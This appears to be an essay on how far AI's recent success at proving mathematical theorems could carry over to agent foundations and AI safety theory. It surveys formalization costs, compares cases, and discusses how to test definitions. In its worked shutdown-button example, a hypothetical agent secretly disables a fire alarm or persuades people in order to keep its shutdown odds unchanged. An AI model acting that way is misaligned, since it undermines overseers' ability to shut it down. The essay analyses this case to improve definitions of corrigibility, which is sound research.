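The work took about a week and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean. The agents read around 100 billion tokens, 90 percent of them from a cache, and wrote about 300 million. The estimated cost was $135,000, or 22 cents per line. Formalizing this known proof took about twenty times as many output tokens as the 14 million Anthropic's model used to find its new 3-SAT algorithm.

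Kevin Buzzard's tests for AI-generated Lean code, from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), matter even when the theorem is already known. The code is useful for learning theory only if its definitions of terms such as "smooth" match the ones geometers use.

The team says it has already used the library to extend parts of singular learning theory, and it expects to automate more of the theory, including work on sampling. Its longer-term aim is to shape how models learn, which it calls patterning. Clark doesn't name any new theorem that has come from this work. The clearest benefit so far is that a small organization can now take on a kind of project that used to require too much time and money. The project was in learning theory, where mathematicians had already settled the relevant definitions, and it didn't test whether AI agents can find a definition of agency or corrigibility.

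On December 6, Bhatt and Kollár (2026), in *Resolutions*, released Lean code from an anonymous sender. The code proves resolution of singularities in positive and mixed characteristic. Positive characteristic includes arithmetic modulo a prime, such as the arithmetic modulo 3 used for cap sets. Mathematicians had known the positive-characteristic result only up to dimension three. The code has about 4.5 million lines and took several days to compile. Bhatt and Kollár don't say how the sender produced it. The new cases don't help learning theory much, because its parameters are real numbers, but they are another example of progress on a question that was precisely stated from the start.

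### Mistakes in judgment

Resolution wants to automate much more than writing Lean, and Jacob Pfau, who works there, has described a risk in doing so. Human scientists correct many of their errors because different groups work independently and make different mistakes. If copies of one model, or of a few closely related models, do most of a field's research, they may all make the same mistake, and no independent group will notice.

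Pfau argues that people can't check only the parts of the work that require judgment, because every stage involves it. A model that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns are interesting enough to report. Pfau expects the problem to get worse as models move beyond what people can do. Models can now learn from many clear explanations of proofs written by people, but there will be fewer such examples for work that no person could have done.

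Copies of a model can share the same mistakes. This is a particular concern for agent foundations, where much depends on definitions that no proof checker can evaluate. If every copy accepts the same flawed definition of counterfactuals, asking more copies won't reveal the flaw.

Debate is one method that might help. One model criticizes a proposed answer, another may defend it, and a judge scores it. Pfau investigated why it helps to generate more criticisms. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary criticisms improved the results a great deal. Using the same number of attempts to find the single most damaging criticism added little, except in one test on programming problems. Averaging reduces random errors but doesn't remove an error that all the copies share, so these results do little to ease Pfau's main worry.

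### Why there is no success rate

Wentworth and Lorell's work, the game-theory post and the Resolution team's work all used AI for whatever the research required. None of them was a systematic trial like Adamczewski and Bloom's, which gave several models a fixed list of Erdős conjectures and published every failure.

The field's small size makes such a trial difficult. A reply in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* quotes a 2025 review of AI safety research, which names eight people working on agent foundations and ten of the field's outputs. Some of the ten, such as Alex Altair's, are essays rather than theorems. If models were as good at agent theory as at the rest of mathematics, and matched the success rate of OpenAI's October release, about 6 percent, a trial on ten problems would produce 0.6 solutions on average and would more likely than not produce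 none.

Researchers could get more problems by making existing criticisms of a theory precise. Cole Wyeth's *AIXI Agent foundations* is a series of posts about AIXI, the ideal agent that can't be part of any of the worlds it considers. People usually describe AIXI's limitations informally. Wyeth wants to state them rigorously within the theory, and expects that many can be repaired there or won't arise in practice. Each limitation stated rigorously becomes a problem that a theorem prover can attempt.

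## What the cases share, where they differ and whether the progress transfers

Here is how twelve cases compare on the four questions. The last four belong to agent foundations.

| Case | Was the statement fixed first? | How does anyone check an answer? | Was the method in the literature? | What did the solver have to invent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap sets in eight dimensions | Yes | A program tests every pair of points | Partly: people supplied the greedy program | A rule for ranking the points |
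| Hadamard matrix of order 668 | Yes | A program compares every pair of rows | The block arrangement was; the search is unpublished | Four sequences of 166 signs |
| Jacobian conjecture | Yes | By hand | Unknown, though calculus and algebra are enough | A polynomial map |
| Erdős Problem 728 | No, forum participants agreed on a reading | Lean | Mostly | A version in which $k$ grows |
| Unit distances | Yes | Specialists read the proof | The ingredients were | A way to turn ever larger number fields into points |
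| 3-SAT | Yes | Lean and specialists | Partly | A new way to split up a large sum |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Lean | Partly: it adapts an idea of Stepanov's | A substitute for differentiating whole numbers |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | Yes, after decades of work on axioms | A proof checker, and experts who judge the statement | Partly: it rests on earlier human work | A proof that the theory meets the conditions |
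| Cooperation between FairBots with limited searches | Yes | A proof | Löb's theorem was | A version of the theorem for limited proofs |
| Logical induction | No, there was a list of desirable properties | Proofs, and judgment about the criterion | The tools were | The criterion |
| Five-and-ten problem | No | Test cases | No accepted method exists | A definition of logical counterfactuals, still missing |
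| Corrigibility | No, researchers dispute the requirements | Test cases, some of them disputed | Only for parts of the problem | An agreed definition and an agent that meets it, both missing |

Each AI success in the table started from a statement whose meaning people had agreed on by the time of the successful attempt. This matters more than the problem's field. Critch's theorem about FairBots is as precise as anything on Thomas Bloom's list, but Problem 728 and the existence of Yang–Mills theory had no agreed meaning at first.

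The cases differ much less in their methods. Most of the AI results recombine known techniques, and so does the proof that logical inductors exist.

The table also reflects what people choose to test and publish. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems require a proof of a general statement. Such problems can't appear on lists like FrontierMath: Open Problems or HorizonMath, a similar collection of 101 problems, because a program must be able to check the answers. Lean can handle many more problems, but someone has to put each one into a suitable form. For example, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the fewest colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. A model can't prove or disprove a "how many" question, so Adamczewski and Bloom replaced it with three conjectures, one for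 each number. Where Erdős's wording could be read as several different questions, Bloom picked the one that best captured its spirit.

People therefore chose and shaped the questions before any model started. Hardly anyone asked the models to do that work, so we can't judge from the published record how well they would have done it.

### Why success may not carry over

A theorem prover needs a statement to prove, and for some mathematicians, finding that statement is most of the work. Adamczewski and Bloom end their paper by noting that their test measures how well AI solves problems rather than how well it finds them. They quote Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, who often finds discovering the statement of a crucial lemma much harder than proving it. Litt sees his research mainly as a search for the simplest cases that mathematicians don't yet understand, and only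 secondarily as solving problems.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) gives the example of a theorem in algebra that he considers his second best. Its proof takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are ready, and preparing those mostly means replacing the axioms in a dozen or so older papers with slightly more general ones. The hard part was suspecting that such a theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. Bessis later used one of the definitions to solve a classical problem. He never wrote out the hundreds of pages of preliminaries. An AI system might now do so for him, but only because he had already chosen the definitions.

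If AI could prove theorems instantly, the speedup to a project would depend on how much of the work is proving. For logical induction, for example, finding the idea took about ten months and cleaning up the theory took six more. If AI had done the cleanup instantly, the project would have been only 1.6 times as fast.

Nobody knows how to write a scoring function for definitions. One could count how many desirable properties follow from a definition, but every property follows from a definition that nothing can meet, so an impossible definition would get a perfect score. One could also require proof that something meets the definition, which would rule out impossible definitions but not irrelevant ones.

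A definition can also be consistent and easy to meet but lead to useless theorems. If a safe agent is defined as one that never takes a forbidden action, a prover can show that a safe agent exists for every task, because an agent that does nothing qualifies. This worry is realistic, since Aletheia gave 50 technically correct answers to misread Erdős problems. People could compare those answers with what Erdős probably meant, but a researcher who is still working out what "safe" should mean has less to compare with.

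Models also have little to learn from in agent foundations. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, argues that AI's success in mathematics depends on training on theories that people have built and rebuilt over centuries. Agent foundations has few papers, and they disagree about basic definitions. This objection is weaker for mathematical tools, which can come from other fields. The proof about logical induction used a fixed-point theorem and ideas from betting markets, both of which have large literatures, and models are good at finding such connections.

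Some people who know the field doubt that it has many suitable problems. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, one reader writes that many of its problems are either ill-defined or too hard. Programs are so varied that it is hard to prove anything about them in general, so researchers make progress only where there is enough extra structure. Modal agents are a good example, because their restricted form makes the result of every match computable. The reader adds that logical counterfactuals are "nonexistent objects", and that even listing the properties they should have would take philosophical progress. A working mathematician who sometimes thinks about these problems agreed.

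Another commenter, who had been away from the field for a couple of years, doubts that anyone can "feasibly point people at the parts of the problem that matter". If researchers can't explain the problem to capable mathematicians, they will probably have trouble explaining it to a model too. But this is one person's experience, and the commenter admits it could be a delusion.

### Testing many definitions quickly

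AI could help a great deal even if people still have to propose every definition. In an interview with Epoch AI, Litt said that the main benefit of running many searches would be to make it very easy to try the first dumb idea one thinks of. Someone looking for an example with certain properties may need several days to try a few obvious candidates, and may never get around to it. The same is true of someone with a half-formed definition, because working out what it implies can take weeks and usually shows that the definition is wrong.

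Suppose a researcher wants to define what it means for an agent to leave its shutdown button alone. If the agent does nothing, there is a 10 percent chance that people will press the button.

The researcher might first propose that the agent's action must not change this chance. But then the agent would be allowed to switch off a fire alarm, which would make most people press the button if they knew, as long as it hid this well enough to keep the chance at 10 percent. The definition also forbids the agent from fixing a fault that worries people, because they would then be less likely to press the button.

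A second version requires the chance of a press to be what it would be if people knew everything the agent had done. This allows the repair and forbids the hidden change to the alarm. But it also lets the agent switch off the alarm openly and persuade people not to mind.

A third version uses the judgment people had before the agent could influence them. The chance of a press must be what it would be if someone had told them everything in advance. With some invented numbers, the three definitions give these verdicts:

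| What the agent does | Actual chance of a press | If people knew everything | If they had known in advance | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mends a fault that worried people | 2% | 2% | 2% | Forbids | Allows | Allows |
| Switches off the alarm and hides it | 10% | 90% | 90% | Allows | Forbids | Forbids |
| Switches off the alarm and talks people round | 10% | 10% | 90% | Allows | Allows | Forbids |
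| Causes a delay and reports it honestly, but nobody reads the report | 10% | 30% | 30% | Allows | Forbids | Forbids |

The third version handles the first three cases correctly, but it counts people's failure to read an honest report against the agent. The researcher could revise it again to count only ignorance that the agent caused. That would require defining "caused by the agent", which raises questions about counterfactuals again.

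A model could do much of this work. Once someone has written the definitions as formulas, a program can search for cases where the definitions give different results. In a more realistic setting with many steps and several agents, a theorem prover could derive consequences that would take a person weeks to derive. People would still have to judge in each case whether the agent's behaviour is acceptable.

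This also changes the estimate for logical induction. If Garrabrant spent part of those ten months working out the consequences of failed ideas, AI could have shortened that part too. His first version of the criterion failed because no computable market could meet it.

Other flaws show up only in practice. Tao uses the same loop to work out what mathematicians want from problem solving. He begins with "solve as many unsolved problems as possible", which would reward wrong solutions, so he adds that someone must verify them. But a proof can be verified without anyone understanding it, so he also requires clear communication. In his final version, the community must digest and accept the result and build it into the field's standard theory. Mathematicians learned about these flaws from experience, such as receiving a stream of false proofs of the Riemann hypothesis by email. A theory of agents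 may also have flaws that nobody notices until engineers try to use it.

### Forecasts that failed

The other main argument for transfer is that AI may get better at theory-building as it gets better at everything else. Litt's forecasts show how quickly expectations about AI in mathematics have changed. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, a cofounder of the company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not autonomously produce papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He offered three-to-one odds, so he needed at least a 75% chance of winning to avoid an expected loss. By February 2026 he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

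The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026) judges that AI at the end of 2025 was better at mathematics than students but worse than professors. In his Epoch AI interview that January, Litt compared the open problems AI had solved to easy or middling problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He said that models had not really succeeded where a problem required creativity. OpenAI's model disproved the unit-distance conjecture four months later, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* reports that Litt had conceded the bet by August. He still thought models couldn't do certain kinds of high-quality research, but expected this to be a matter of "(not too much) time".

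In January Litt had also given a reason to expect theory-building to improve along with everything else. He thought the biggest obstacle was that models could not carry out tasks that take a person six months, and that this was not special to mathematics. He saw a continuum between applying a known technique and developing a new one, since a new technique may combine a hundred existing things. He considered time spent on the problem a necessary ingredient, but wasn't sure it was the only one.

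These forecasts all concerned results that experts can judge by familiar standards, and the AI successes that proved them wrong mostly answered questions people had already asked. The failed forecasts are a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that AI will never build theories, but we can't use them to predict when it will. In September, the summary of a conversation between Li and Litt (2026), in *Daniel Litt*, still listed theory-building and identifying the right questions among the things models struggle with.

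### AI theory-building so far

Liu describes a case in which an AI system did propose a useful definition. Alec Shelley and Henry Bosch were working on two problems that seemed related. One concerns stationary geodesic networks, which are made of the straightest possible paths and balance at every junction. The other concerns point particles that collide according to Newton's laws. Shelley and Bosch used Pharos, a system in which several AI agents try different routes to a proof and share verified results.

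Pharos did not improve their construction on its first attempt. They then gave it Bosch's earlier paper and a new lower bound, and after about an hour it improved one of Bosch's bounds from faster than exponential to exponential. Bosch suggested that the two problems might fit into a common framework. In 30 to 60 minutes, Pharos produced a manuscript that treated both problems under one definition, using the mathematics physicists use to describe moving bodies. Pharos came up with the definition, and a person chose the name "collision systems".

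When Shelley and Bosch asked Pharos to optimize the bounds, it also narrowed the range for the base of the exponential. The lower limit rose from about 1.26 to 1.32, under a relaxed version of the problem, and the upper limit fell from 8 to 3.98. Shelley and Bosch spent several days simplifying the proof with Claude Fable before posting it. They report that Claude Fable 5.1 alone had failed to find a common framework.

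This is theory-building on a small scale. Pharos chose a definition that made new theorems possible, without being given one. But Bosch had already suspected that a common definition existed, and Bessis found that step the hardest in his own work. Pharos also had an unusually clear target, because the definition had to cover two precise problems. Liu, who helped build Pharos, gives only a short account of the work, so outsiders can't tell how many similar attempts have failed.

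Of the AI results, this case most resembles the discovery of logical induction. Garrabrant's criterion also unified two precise results, although he had to notice the connection himself. Most problems in agent foundations don't yet have two good partial solutions to unify.

A second case described by Liu went less well. A matroid is an abstract structure that records which subsets of a collection are independent, as some sets of vectors are, and each matroid has a Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomial. One conjecture was that all the roots of this polynomial are real, and another was that its coefficients are log-concave, meaning that the square of each coefficient is at least the product of its two neighbours. An earlier system, Rethlas, which pairs an agent that writes proofs with one that checks them, found a counterexample to the first conjecture in just under five hours.

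The mathematicians using Rethlas turned its counterexample into a general method and explained it geometrically. They then used the method to show that the coefficients can rise, fall and rise again, as in 1, 5, 3, 4. This refuted both conjectures, because either one would imply that the coefficients never rise again after falling. In the example, 3² is less than 5 × 4. Rethlas had not generalized its construction or connected it to the second conjecture. However, its prompt covered only the roots, so the case doesn't show what it would have done if asked for a general method.

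Models can also propose many questions. In the discussion of *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a mathematician announced a public collection of AI safety problems to draw other mathematicians into the subject. Claude and GPT had generated more than 100 pages of open problems for it, organized into eight research agendas. The collection had opened that day, and the mathematician didn't say how many of the problems were well-posed or important. Someone who knows the subject will have to read them to judge that.

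### What people still have to choose and understand

In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Tao warns that people are using up the supply of fruitful open problems in mathematics. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves. Such an effort would be welcome in agent foundations, if anyone could state the problems well enough to attract it.

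Braverman, who wants mathematicians to decide openly what matters, compares easily produced proofs to gold. If someone discovered how to make gold, nobody would blame appraisers for lowering its price the same day.

This argument only partly fits agent foundations. People have to decide how much usefulness they would give up for control, and whether a car should let a toddler switch it off. But whether a definition of agency describes the AI systems that companies build is a question of fact, and a capable model could eventually judge it better than people can.

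People also need to understand the answer. Tao suggests that people should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, even if a computer has verified the proof. In most of mathematics this protects the field's shared understanding, and in agent foundations it would also have a practical purpose. An engineer who relies on a theorem about shutdown has to know whether its assumptions hold for a particular system, which is hard to judge if nobody understands why the theorem needs them.

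AI is already involved in this stage too. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) points out that Tao's explanation of the Jacobian counterexample included ideas that, as he disclosed, came from AI. It also argues that mathematicians make deeper progress by solving problems themselves, so AI may weaken the abilities they need to judge its work.

It matters little whether a person or a model explains a theorem about polynomial maps, since readers can check the explanation against the proof. A model's argument that some definition of corrigibility is the right one is harder to check. If the definition is meant to establish whether such models can be trusted, people would need reasons to accept it that don't depend on trusting the model.
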